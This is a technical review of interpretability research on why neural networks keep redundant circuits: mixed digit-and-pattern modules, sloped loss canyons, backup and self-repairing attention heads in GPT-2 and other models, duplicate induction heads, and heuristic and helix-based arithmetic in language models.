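On the star-shaped graphs, the lookup was far easier to learn than the backward search, and most models learned only the lookup. Vaintrob and Panickssery (2023) report in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* that a small image network learned both solutions to a task where the two were roughly equal in difficulty.

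Their companion post, *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks* (2023), describes how they made the images. They started with MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They then generated random black-and-white patterns of 6 by 6 squares, gave each pattern a random label from 0 to 9, and enlarged it to the size of a digit image. Each training image was the pixel-by-pixel average of a digit and a pattern with the same label. A network could therefore find the label by recognizing the digit or by memorizing each pattern's label.

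A convolutional network trained only on these mixed images reached about 95% accuracy on them. It also scored more than 50% on digits alone and on patterns alone, where guessing would give 10%. It had never seen an unmixed image, so these two scores may understate how much it learned about each cue.

For most of the later measurements, Vaintrob and Panickssery used a network with extra pretraining that made it highly accurate on digits alone and on patterns alone as well. They did this to get a cleaner signal. They say that, from quick observations, the network trained only on mixed images behaved similarly. But the extra pretraining trained the network to use each cue separately, so only the original network is evidence that ordinary training leads a network to learn both cues. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* does not mention the extra pretraining. It also describes the patterns as 4 by 4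 squares, so the two posts may not describe the same networks.

### What a second module is worth

Vaintrob and Panickssery call each circuit that reads one of the cues a module. They use a simple calculation to explain why a second module helps even though the first could in principle be enough on its own.

Suppose each module classifies 90% of images correctly with near certainty and assigns equal probability to all ten labels on the rest. With ties broken at random, its accuracy is 91%. The images it classifies with near certainty add almost nothing to the loss, and each of the others adds $\log 10$, or about 2.3, so its average loss is 0.23. Suppose the network then adds the logits of two such modules whose failures are independent. If only one module fails, its logits are equal across labels and don't change the other's prediction. The network's output is uniform only when both modules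 fail, which happens on 1% of images.

| Modules | Images on which all fail | Accuracy | Loss | Reduction from the latest module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 2.3 | |
| 1 | 10% | 91% | 0.23 | 2.07 |
| 2 | 1% | 99.1% | 0.023 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 99.91% | 0.0023 | 0.0207 |

The second module removes nine tenths of the remaining loss, so gradient descent favors learning and keeping it. A third would also remove nine tenths of what remained, but that is only a tenth as much loss as the second removed, so the gradient towards it would be correspondingly weaker. At some point, memorizing the few remaining images might be easier than building another module.

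The result depends heavily on the two modules failing independently. If the second module failed on half of the images that the first got wrong, the loss would fall only to 0.115. If it failed on all of them, the loss would not fall.

Each cue determines the label of every image, so the cues are exactly redundant. The modules that read them are only partially redundant, because one may fail on a messily written 4 and the other on a pattern it has not memorized.

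Adding logits is also the correct way to combine independent evidence. Take two labels that are equally likely beforehand, and let $A$ and $B$ stand for what two circuits detect. If $A$ and $B$ are independent once the label is known, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(1\mid A,B)}{P(0\mid A,B)} = \log\frac{P(A\mid 1)}{P(A\mid 0)} + \log\frac{P(B\mid 1)}{P(B\mid 0)} .$$

The left side is the logit that a well-calibrated network should output, and each term on the right can be computed by a single circuit. If each circuit's evidence favours the correct label by 100 to 1, two circuits together give odds of 10,000 to 1 and three give a million to 1. The average loss falls about a hundredfold with each added circuit, apart from a logarithmic factor. A network can add these terms easily because its last layer already computes weighted sums.

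This describes an idealized network. Real circuits share inputs and often fail together, and adding the logits of two identical circuits would count the same evidence twice.

### Sloped canyons

Vaintrob and Panickssery then damaged one module at a time and measured the loss. They used the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, whose top eigenvectors are the directions in weight space along which the loss curves upward most sharply. To damage the pattern module, they took one of these directions for images of patterns alone, $v$, and removed the part of it that lay along the top directions for digits alone. The change in the weights was

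$$\Delta\theta = t\,(I - V^{T}V)\,v ,$$

where the rows of $V$ are the top directions for digits and $t$ sets how far the weights move.

The loss on digits alone barely changed, while the loss on patterns alone became high. The loss on mixed images also rose, but only to about a tenth of the loss on patterns alone. This rise surprised Vaintrob and Panickssery, who had expected that removing one of the redundant modules would not raise the loss on mixed images.

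Let $x$ be the damage to the pattern module and $y$ the damage to the digit module. If either module were enough by itself, the loss might look like $x^2y^2$, which is zero as long as one module is intact. They therefore expected two flat canyons along the axes, crossing at the origin. Instead, they found canyons with sloping floors. The loss rose both when stepping sideways out of a canyon and when moving along its floor away from the origin, where both modules work.

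The calculation for independent failures gives this shape if we let the damage vary. Suppose an intact module fails on a share $c$ of the images, and damage raises this to $c+x^2$ for one module and $c+y^2$ for the other. The share on which both fail is

$$(c+x^2)(c+y^2) = c^2 + c\,(x^2+y^2) + x^2y^2 .$$

The last term produces the flat canyons, and the middle term tilts their floors because even intact modules make mistakes. Completely destroying one module raises the loss from 0.023 to 0.23 when $c = 0.1$, but does not raise it when $c = 0$.

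Near the origin, $x^2y^2$ is negligible and the middle term is the same in every direction, so the canyons merge into a round bowl. Similarly, Vaintrob and Panickssery could not easily distinguish the directions that preserved one module from other high-curvature directions close to the minimum. The module-preserving directions had curvature within the range of the top ten or so eigenvalues, in a task where they estimate that roughly a hundred directions matter.

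The gradient that repairs the pattern module is proportional to $c+y^2$, which is 1 when the digit module does not work at all and 0.1 once it works as well as it can. Learning the digits therefore slows the learning of the patterns tenfold but doesn't stop it. In a flat canyon, the learning of the patterns would stop, and the network would be stuck with whichever module it learned first. Vaintrob and Panickssery also say, without using the formula, that sloped canyons let a network learn one module and then slide down towards having both.

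### Held in place or left alone

In this account, the modules persist because removing either one raises the loss, whereas exactly redundant heuristics persist because no gradient favours one over the other. Finding two working circuits in a trained network is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what it contributed, is the natural test, but a rise in the loss does not show that the part held information the rest of the network lacks. Suppose two exact copies of a circuit each contribute 5 to the correct answer's margin. Removing one copy raises the loss about 150 times, from 0.000045 to 0.0067, even though the network has lost only confidence, not information. The steering experiment has the same weakness because it damaged the pattern module without strengthening the digit module to compensate. Some of the slope may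 therefore come from lost confidence.

A better test would be to remove one module, multiply the other's logits by the constant that minimizes training loss, and compare that loss with the original. For exact copies, doubling the remaining logits restores the original loss. For the two modules in the calculation, scaling doesn't help, because the remaining module's prediction is evenly split on 10% of images and multiplying its logits leaves it evenly split. The posts do not include this comparison.

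Repeating the test during training would also help. If partially redundant modules eventually fit every training image, the slope shrinks along with the residuals, and the final network may look as flat as one with exact copies. Exact copies would show no slope after rescaling even early in training, when the residuals are large.

Another option is to damage one module slightly, strengthen the other to compensate, and resume training. Training should undo the change if the gradient holds both modules in place, but the new balance should remain if the modules are exact copies.

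### Stepwise search and shallow circuits

Vaintrob and Panickssery use these results to argue that gradient descent makes whichever small change lowers the loss now, rather than selecting among finished solutions. These changes are the "low-hanging fruit" of the title. They are arguing against the common view that large networks tend towards simple solutions because a simple solution leaves many weights free to vary and so occupies a larger region of weight space.

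Their example compares two algorithms with the same loss. One consists of two circuits that lower the loss independently, and each circuit needs 10 parameters to be right. The other needs only 15 parameters, but doesn't lower the loss until all 15 are right. If each parameter had two possible settings and the right ones had to be found by guessing, finding the two circuits one after the other would take up to $2 \times 2^{10}$, or 2,048, guesses. Finding the single algorithm would take up to $2^{15}$, or 32,768, which is sixteen times as many even though it has fewer parameters.

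They therefore expect trained networks to contain many shallow circuits and heuristics whose outputs add up, even where a simpler algorithm exists. They also expect these circuits to last, because refining a solution that already works reasonably well is easier than replacing it. In their small models, they found that the large circuits mostly survived to the end of training, but noted that a network running out of capacity may overwrite old ones.

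The numbers are only an illustration, because gradient descent does not guess parameters at random. Vaintrob and Panickssery acknowledge that the number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a circuit is to learn. They also note that later circuits can use the outputs of earlier ones, so a network might build a deep algorithm in steps if each step lowers the loss. This fits the path-finding results, where models learned the backward search more readily once the training data included shorter versions of it. The argument depends on whether an algorithm has useful intermediate stages, which a shallow sum of circuits always has and some deep algorithms also have.

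The argument also covers only what a network learns first. It doesn't rule out that weight decay, or some other pressure unrelated to the training error, could later favour the simpler algorithm.

Vaintrob and Panickssery's second experiment gave mixed evidence. They trained a small network on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Networks often solve this with several parallel circuits, each based on waves of a different frequency. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks. The circuits in Vaintrob and Panickssery's network appeared in sequence, as the two had predicted, but often two or three appeared together or in quick succession.

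Purely greedy search should produce circuits one at a time, at independent random times, so these clusters are evidence against it. Flat canyons would make simultaneous learning more likely, and Vaintrob and Panickssery conclude that both mechanisms may be involved. But independent random events also cluster by chance. If the circuits arrived at a constant average rate, about one gap in ten would be shorter than a tenth of the average gap. Whether the pairs are surprising depends on how many there were and how close together they formed. Vaintrob and Panickssery say they have not done that analysis.

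The evidence for the digits is also informal. It consists of two blog posts about small networks, with most of the results in graphs, and Vaintrob and Panickssery call it a proof of concept. They cite related work by Liu, Gan and Tegmark, who found that a network formed separate modules for different solutions and combined their outputs by voting. This is a useful precedent, but Liu and colleagues used a training method that encouraged sparse, modular weights, so their result is weaker evidence about ordinary training.

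### Why both cues survived here

Whether a network learns both cues depends partly on their relative strength. In the one-layer model used earlier for a strong and a weak feature, each feature's share of the logit is proportional to the square of its value. The table gives the result when training has brought an image with both cues to a margin of 5.

| Value of the second cue (first = 1) | Second cue's part of the logit | Probability of the correct label from the second cue alone |
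|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

When two cues are equally strong, the network learns to use both, even though they are exactly redundant and neither corrects the other's mistakes. So the cues don't strictly need to fail on different examples for the network to learn both.

A deeper network may not learn both cues even when they are equally strong. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks learned only one of two similar features. Whether a network learns the second feature depends on how much error remains after it learns the first. In their main theorem, the network could memorize the images that lacked one of the features because there were few of them. With the mixed digits, every image that the digit module has difficulty classifying still has a pattern on it. If such images are common, they provide a steady training signal for learning the patterns, and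 the same applies in reverse.

Whether a network learns both cues also depends on how quickly it learns each one. Vaintrob and Panickssery designed the two cues to be about equally complex, and they report that the network learned both at comparable rates. The patterns had random labels, so the network had to memorize them, which presumably took time, and it probably also learned to read unusual handwriting gradually. Neither module could then remove most of the error before the other began to form.

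The Dominoes images differ in this respect because a network can fit nearly all of them by telling 0 from 1 before it has learned much about cars and trucks. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) also uses handwritten digits joined to small photographs to show how strongly ordinary image networks prefer the simpler cue. In the two-moons task, once the network had used horizontal position, it likewise had little error left to correct by learning vertical position.

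An experimenter could test this explanation directly on the mixed digits by replacing the many random patterns with just ten, one for each label. The network would learn these almost immediately and make very few mistakes with them. If both modules survived because of learning speed and leftover errors, the network's accuracy on digits alone should drop sharply. The experimenter could then gradually increase the number of patterns to find the point at which the network starts to learn the digits again.

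## Backup attention heads in language models

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, the smallest version of the 2019 language model, and found attention heads that seemed to do a job only when the heads that normally did it were switched off. The network trained on mixed digits and patterns, by contrast, used both of its modules all the time.

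### Three heads that supply a name

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream (unrelated to the residual on an example). An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. At each position, it assigns a weight to each token so far and copies in a weighted mixture of their information. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Every layer also contains an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. The model computes its logits from the running total at the last position. Because that total is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each head adds to a particular logit, which they call the head's direct effect.

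Another way to measure a head's importance is ablation, which replaces the head's output and lets the rest of the model run. Zero is the simplest replacement, but later layers may rely on the head's usual output. Wang and colleagues therefore used the head's average output on similar sentences with three unrelated names, which removes information about who is who but keeps the grammar.

"Interpretability in the Wild" studies how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A model can find the answer by ignoring whichever name appears twice. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

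Most of the answer comes from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer. Wang and colleagues call them name movers because they attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction. Earlier heads detect that "John" is repeated and reduce the name movers' attention to it. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to, which may keep the model from giving a wrong answer high probability.

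Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads then supplied the name, and Wang and colleagues labelled the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. Only four of these behave much like the originals. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second.

Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't have reacted to the ablation of 9.6 and 9.9. All heads in a layer read the same input, so these two produce the same output whether or not 9.6 and 9.9 are switched off. The suppressing heads did react by lowering the correct name's logit less than before, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it.

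Wang and colleagues' full circuit has 26 heads and reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently. In the worst case, the resulting logit differences were 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original logit difference, so the circuit probably still omits many of the model's backup mechanisms.

### How much of the lost effect comes back

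In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, and compared each later layer's direct effect before and after. In one example of what they called the Hydra effect, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

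Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was removed, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. Only part of this came from other attention layers taking over. The late MLPs normally lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less once the layer promoting that token was removed. By layer 23 of 32, where the compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from the MLPs.

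*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) explains why this second effect doesn't require a spare copy. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, so that together they add 0.3. Ablating the early component removes both contributions. The logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, so the model appears to have repaired 0.7 of the damage.

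Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They tested Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, mostly on a million tokens each. If a head directly added 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowered that logit by only 0.2, they counted the other 0.3 as self-repair.

Many heads in the later layers showed some repair on average, but the amount varied widely. The same head might show almost no repair on one token and so much on another that ablating it improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relationship to the damage from ablation. Rushing and Nanda give no overall percentage for repair because direct effects are often close to zero, and dividing by them produces extreme values.

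They also found repair for heads in the very last layer of Pythia-1B. In that model the last MLP runs alongside the attention heads, so no later head or MLP could compensate. What remains is normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a number $S$ proportional to its overall size. Ablating a head that agreed with the rest of the model makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything else is scaled up. If $D$ is the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

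$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D .$$

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a token's logit of 10, and ablating the head increases the scale by 2%. The first term is then $+0.2$ and the second is $-0.51$. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so normalization makes up more than a third of the head's contribution. It restores none of the information the head supplied, because it scales up the logits of other likely tokens in the same proportion.

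Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization contributes about 30%. In some places they describe this as a share of the repair, but they calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect. If the model repaired half of a head's effect, 30% of the effect would be 60% of the repair. They used only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, and limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging. They treat the result as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement.

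Some of the remaining repair comes from a few neurons that suppress the head's output and stop when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP compensated for at least 10% of one head's effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined. But the neurons responsible changed from one prompt to another. Neither study measures how much of the repair comes from a second circuit doing the same job, and that share could be considerably less than the reported 70%.

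### Eight heads that learn the same operation

Small networks make it easier to tell whether there are several copies. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Each training sequence shows two handwritten characters with their labels, then repeats one of the characters. For the sequence A, 0, B, 1, A, the answer is 0. The labels change at random between sequences, so the network has to look up the answer in the sequence.

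The solution requires two heads. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each character to the label that follows it. An induction head in the second layer then finds the label that followed the matching character and copies it to the output. Singh and colleagues' network guessed between the two labels for a long time, then quickly reached 99.99% accuracy. Barez and colleagues note that induction heads also appear abruptly during training in language models, at about the time the models become much better at learning from their context.

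All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some extent. The table shows what happened when Singh and colleagues switched some of them off. Guessing between the two labels would give 50% accuracy.

| Second-layer heads in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| Only head 3, the strongest | 98% |
| All except head 3 | about 98% |
| Only head 2 | 75% |
| Only head 5 | 65% |
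| One head active throughout training | near-perfect, but learned later |

Removing any head other than head 3 made almost no difference, because the heads' outputs add up and what remains is usually enough. This is not self-repair, since heads in the same layer cannot react to one another. The result also fits Rushing and Nanda's informal observation that induction heads in language models don't seem to be self-repaired.

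On its own, head 3 gets 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong, while the whole network gets about eight wrong. Lower confidence can't explain this drop in accuracy, because making head 3's output stronger would not change which label has the highest score. The other heads therefore correct some of head 3's mistakes, so the redundancy is partial.

For the last row of the table, Singh and colleagues retrained the network with only one second-layer head active, once for each of the eight heads, and every head learned the task. Head 3 could therefore have learned to get those 1,553 sequences right, but it didn't when trained alongside the others, probably because they had already reduced the residuals on those sequences and left little gradient to correct it. This would be gradient starvation between copies of the same mechanism, much like in the ResNets that Allen-Zhu and Li trained as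 a sum. The copies' different mistakes would then be partly a result of training them together, rather than the original reason the network has several.

Singh and colleagues tested whether later heads form specifically to correct the errors of earlier ones, and got mixed results. When they ran each head alone on the sequences that head 3 got wrong, the other heads mostly did worse than usual. Head 5, for example, scored 56% on them compared with 65% overall. These sequences seem harder for every head. But when they forced each head to attend to the correct label, head 3 made more mistakes copying two of the five labels, and heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two. The heads may have specialized in copying different labels, even though they tend to have trouble finding the right label on the same sequences.

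The strongest induction heads also share three first-layer heads that act as previous-token heads. Each of the three can feed more than one induction head, sometimes together with another previous-token head. An additional induction head can therefore use previous-token heads that the network has already learned. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues gave the network a working first layer from the start, and the sudden drop in loss took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000, though the intervention also made the task slightly easier in another way. Reuse of the first layer might explain why head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest to learn when trained alone.

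### What keeps the extra heads

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the backup behaviour in GPT-2. Because dropout switches off units at random, it favours networks with spare copies of useful units. If it independently switched off each head 10% of the time, two copies would both be off only 1% of the time. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, and Singh and colleagues found duplicate heads in another, so dropout isn't necessary for either. It might still increase redundancy in models that use it, which could be tested by training two otherwise identical models with and without it.

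McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks parts of a network during training, which would favor backup components in the same way, but they have no direct evidence for this. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of ablation studies, argues that redundancy is useful because it makes models robust to losing components. That may well be true of the finished model, but it doesn't explain why training would produce the redundancy, since without dropout the model loses no components during training.

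A better explanation for the backup name movers is that they are useful on other text. Rushing and Nanda observed these heads moving names in ordinary prose. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads moved names on the original task too. Perhaps an earlier head that moves a name also adds a signal that the name has been moved, and later heads contribute less when that signal is present. One head in GPT-2 medium is consistent with this, since it contributed less in proportion to how much of its own output Rushing and Nanda added to its input.

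Backup heads may seem redundant partly because they were tested on a narrow set of sentences. Wang and colleagues point out that gradient descent is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant modules, but that modules can look redundant on a small part of the training data. Heads that overlap on sentences about Mary and John may each lower the loss on other text, and the gradient from that text would then keep them in place.

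Two newer papers support this view. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) identified the 16 heads that mattered most for each of several examples of a copying task in Pythia 410M. Pairs of examples shared only 2 to 10 of these heads, though this was far more than expected by chance, so even a single operation seems to use different heads for different inputs. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed heads that seemed redundant for general language modelling from three models. The models then reproduced 44% to 94% less memorized text, but their language modelling performance stayed about the same on the benchmark used to choose the heads. At least some of the "redundant" heads evidently helped with something that the benchmark did not measure well.

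It is harder to test whether extra heads survive simply because nothing removes them once the loss is low. GPT-2 small's loss on the name task is not especially low. The model gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured its accuracy at 79.7%. Much of the remaining loss may be unavoidable, because a sentence that ends with "gave a drink to" could sensibly continue with "the" or "his". A well-calibrated model would still have a large residual on each such sentence, but the residuals would cancel over many similar ones. The average gradient can therefore vanish while the loss stays well above zero. None of these studies measured how close GPT-2's average gradient was to zero.

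Singh and colleagues' network is a cleaner case, since its loss was close to zero and one induction head would have been enough. All eight remained at the end of training. However, the loss fell a little with each head they switched back on, so a small gradient probably still held the heads in place. This shows that training can keep several copies when the task needs only one, but it doesn't show that there was no pressure to remove them. The training settings that Singh and colleagues list include no weight decay, so only the errors were changing the weights.

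Other evidence on how redundancy changes during training is indirect:

- *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) followed a transformer as it learned to recall paired items. The heads in each layer came to attend to the relevant tokens in a similar way, which again suggests that several heads learn the same operation together.
- *Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) trained GPT-2 from scratch and measured how well a linear model could predict the output of attention from information already present. On this measure, redundancy rose from 0.52 at 10,000 steps to 0.72 at 300,000. But an attention layer can do necessary work even if its output is predictable, so the increase doesn't show that heads became copies of each other.
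- *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traced what appears to be a suppressing head back through the training of a model with 160 million parameters. It gave the relevant word less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. It did not test for backups, but the same method could show whether backup heads form alongside the heads they replace or only afterwards.

Extra heads might survive even when they do harm. In a simplified single-layer attention model, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found that redundant heads kept adding noise to the output under stochastic gradient descent, unless the formula for normalizing attention suppressed them. In a different theoretical model, of in-context regression, redundant components become harmless. Singh and colleagues' copies may also be less permanent than they look, since some of the same researchers had earlier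 found that in-context learning can fade when training continues for much longer.

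## Arithmetic in language models: heuristics or one algorithm

The extra attention heads in the last section mostly did the same job as the main ones. In arithmetic the redundancy is looser, because many neurons each apply a different rough rule and the rules overlap. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) call this a "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They also tracked these rules during training, which gives fairly direct evidence on whether a language model replaces its heuristics.

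### Rules in single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training in arithmetic. The models completed arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and single-token answers. The researchers searched for the relevant neurons using only problems that the model answered correctly.

The main tool was activation patching, which runs the model on one prompt, such as 226 − 68, but replaces one component's output with its output from another prompt, such as 21 + 17. If the prediction moves from 158 towards 38, that component contributes to the answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network then produced the answer. Patching single neurons in those MLPs showed that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%,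 were enough for most of the model's performance on each operation.

Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns:

- **Ranges.** One neuron is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180.
- **Remainders.** Another responds when the answer is divisible by 8.
- **Digit patterns.** Another responds to additions whose answer has a 6 in the tens place.

Some neurons directly raise the logits of the answers that fit their pattern. Others respond to one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers.

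To label a neuron, Nikankin and colleagues compared the arithmetic problems that activated it most with the problems that fit a rule, and accepted the rule if at least 60% matched. In Llama3-8B, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. The researchers had chosen the types of rule by looking at the neurons and tried many versions of each type, so some labels may be imprecise.

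Several rough rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose a model chooses its answer to 226 − 68 from the numbers 0 to 999, and each rule adds 5 to the logit of every number that fits it. The table shows the resulting probability of the correct answer, 158. Rules of these kinds have been found in the models, but this combination and the weight of 5 are only for illustration.

| Rules in use | Probability of 158 |
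|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180; ends in 8 | 25.8% |
| The same two, plus remainder 2 after division by 3 | 76.1% |
| The same two, plus ends in 58 | 92.6% |
| All four | 98.4% |

The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178 tied, and the remainder rule breaks the tie. The remainder rule adds 50 points when the model has only the first two rules, but only 6 when it also has the rule for the last two digits. As with the digit and pattern modules, each extra rule has less error left to remove. The rules are only partially redundant, because the remainder rule might be the one that determines the answer on another sum.

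Ablation supports this account. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other sums. Much of the accuracy survived because other rules still favoured the right answer, and because neurons don't always respond to the sums their rule covers. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same sum reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

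Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had slightly more matching neurons, but those neurons contributed less in total to the correct answer. The model seems to fail because its rules are patchy or weak, not because it has too few.

### Thirteen snapshots of Pythia

Pythia's developers published copies of the model saved during training. Nikankin and colleagues analysed 13 of them, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000.

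The final set of heuristics built up gradually. Some neurons already followed their final rule at step 23,000, and more did so at later checkpoints. Other neurons became heuristic neurons during training but later lost that role. On average, the neurons that lasted to the end accounted for 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution at each checkpoint, so the turnover was mostly among the less important ones.

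No separate algorithm seems to have come before the heuristics in this period or replaced them as a whole. At every checkpoint, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. If a separate algorithm could have done the sums without those neurons, accuracy should have fallen less.

The snapshots leave out the first sixth of training, when an earlier mechanism could have come and gone. The labelling threshold may also exaggerate how many neurons were new, because a neuron whose match with a rule rose from 59% to 61% would count as a new heuristic. These problems affect the history of the rules, but the cause of their persistence is harder to establish. At least three explanations would produce much the same snapshots:

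- Each rule still lowers the loss on some sums, so training holds it in place.
- The rules overlap so much that training no longer pushes any of them out.
- Training does push towards a better algorithm, but too slowly for it to appear by step 143,000.

The damage-and-retrain test described for the digit and pattern modules could distinguish between the first two explanations. Training on many additional sums that the heuristics get wrong would test the third. Nikankin and colleagues ran neither test, and they say it is unclear whether regularization would help.

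### Adding with clock hands

A more orderly account comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the models' internal activity for a number $a$ is close to a "helix", a fixed linear function of

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \qquad T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100 .$$

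Each cosine and sine pair works like a clock hand that goes round once every $T$ numbers. The hand with $T=10$ gives the last digit, and the hand with $T=100$ gives the rough size. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the first hand moves 0.6 of a turn and then 0.9, or 1.5 turns in total, so it ends at the half-turn position, which stands for 5. The second hand moves 0.36 of a turn and then 0.59, ending at 0.95, which stands for about 95, and the last digit of 5 confirms that the answer is 95.

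To test whether GPT-J relies on the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with a changed first number. They then restored the activity for the original number, either in full or as reconstructed from the nine helix terms. In the best layer, the full activity raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34, the reconstruction by 7.21, and a general-purpose compression of the same size by 6.13. They conclude that MLPs 14 to 18 mostly combine the two numbers' helices into one for the answer, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

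How the MLPs combine the helices is still unknown. A network could add angles using the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta ,$$

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that computation. They also allow that the clock method may be one of several working together. The answer's helix mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

### A rough sum and an exact last digit

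Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They approximated the model's MLPs with a larger set of simpler units, followed the connections between them, and tested some of the results by intervening on the model itself.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 through two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer, adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other in effect uses a memorized table for single digits, in which 6 and 9 give an answer ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate only has to fall within five of the true sum, and neither pathway needs to carry a 1. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method with the carry.

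The entry for 6 and 9 also appeared in different kinds of text. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the unit for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A rule used in citations, financial tables and astronomical records receives gradient from all of them, which may help it persist, much as other text may preserve GPT-2's backup heads.

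These are case studies rather than a survey. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The same neurons, described differently

The three accounts overlap a good deal. A neuron whose input rises and falls with period 10, and which is active only near the peak, follows a rule about the last digit. With period 2, the rule is about whether a number is odd or even. With period 100 or the plain term $a$, it is about the range a number falls in. Claude's estimate is also a kind of range rule, and its digit table gives a last-digit rule.

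The helix could also supply a step that the list of heuristics leaves out. A neuron can't respond to answers between 150 and 180 unless the network has already computed the answer approximately. A weighted sum of the two numbers is enough to place the answer in a range, but finding its last digit requires a digit table, the clock method or something similar.

Some differences remain. Nikankin and colleagues found rules about remainders after division by numbers such as 7 and 13, which don't fit the helix's four periods. They worked mainly on Llama3-8B, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out the details of the clock in GPT-J. The curves they fitted to GPT-J's neurons gave about 75% of the real neurons' performance. Separate heuristics or errors in the fit could account for some of the rest.

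The main disagreement is about whether the model computes every answer through one internal representation of the sum. If it does, many of the heuristic neurons are the last stage of a single algorithm, which needs many neurons to turn a sum into one of hundreds of possible tokens. Having so many would then not be evidence that training had failed to consolidate redundant heuristics. If the heuristics instead work independently from the two numbers, the model has many overlapping methods. A good test would be to replace the representation of the sum with that of another sum, changing nothing else. Any remaining support for the original answer would have to come from heuristics that bypass that representation.

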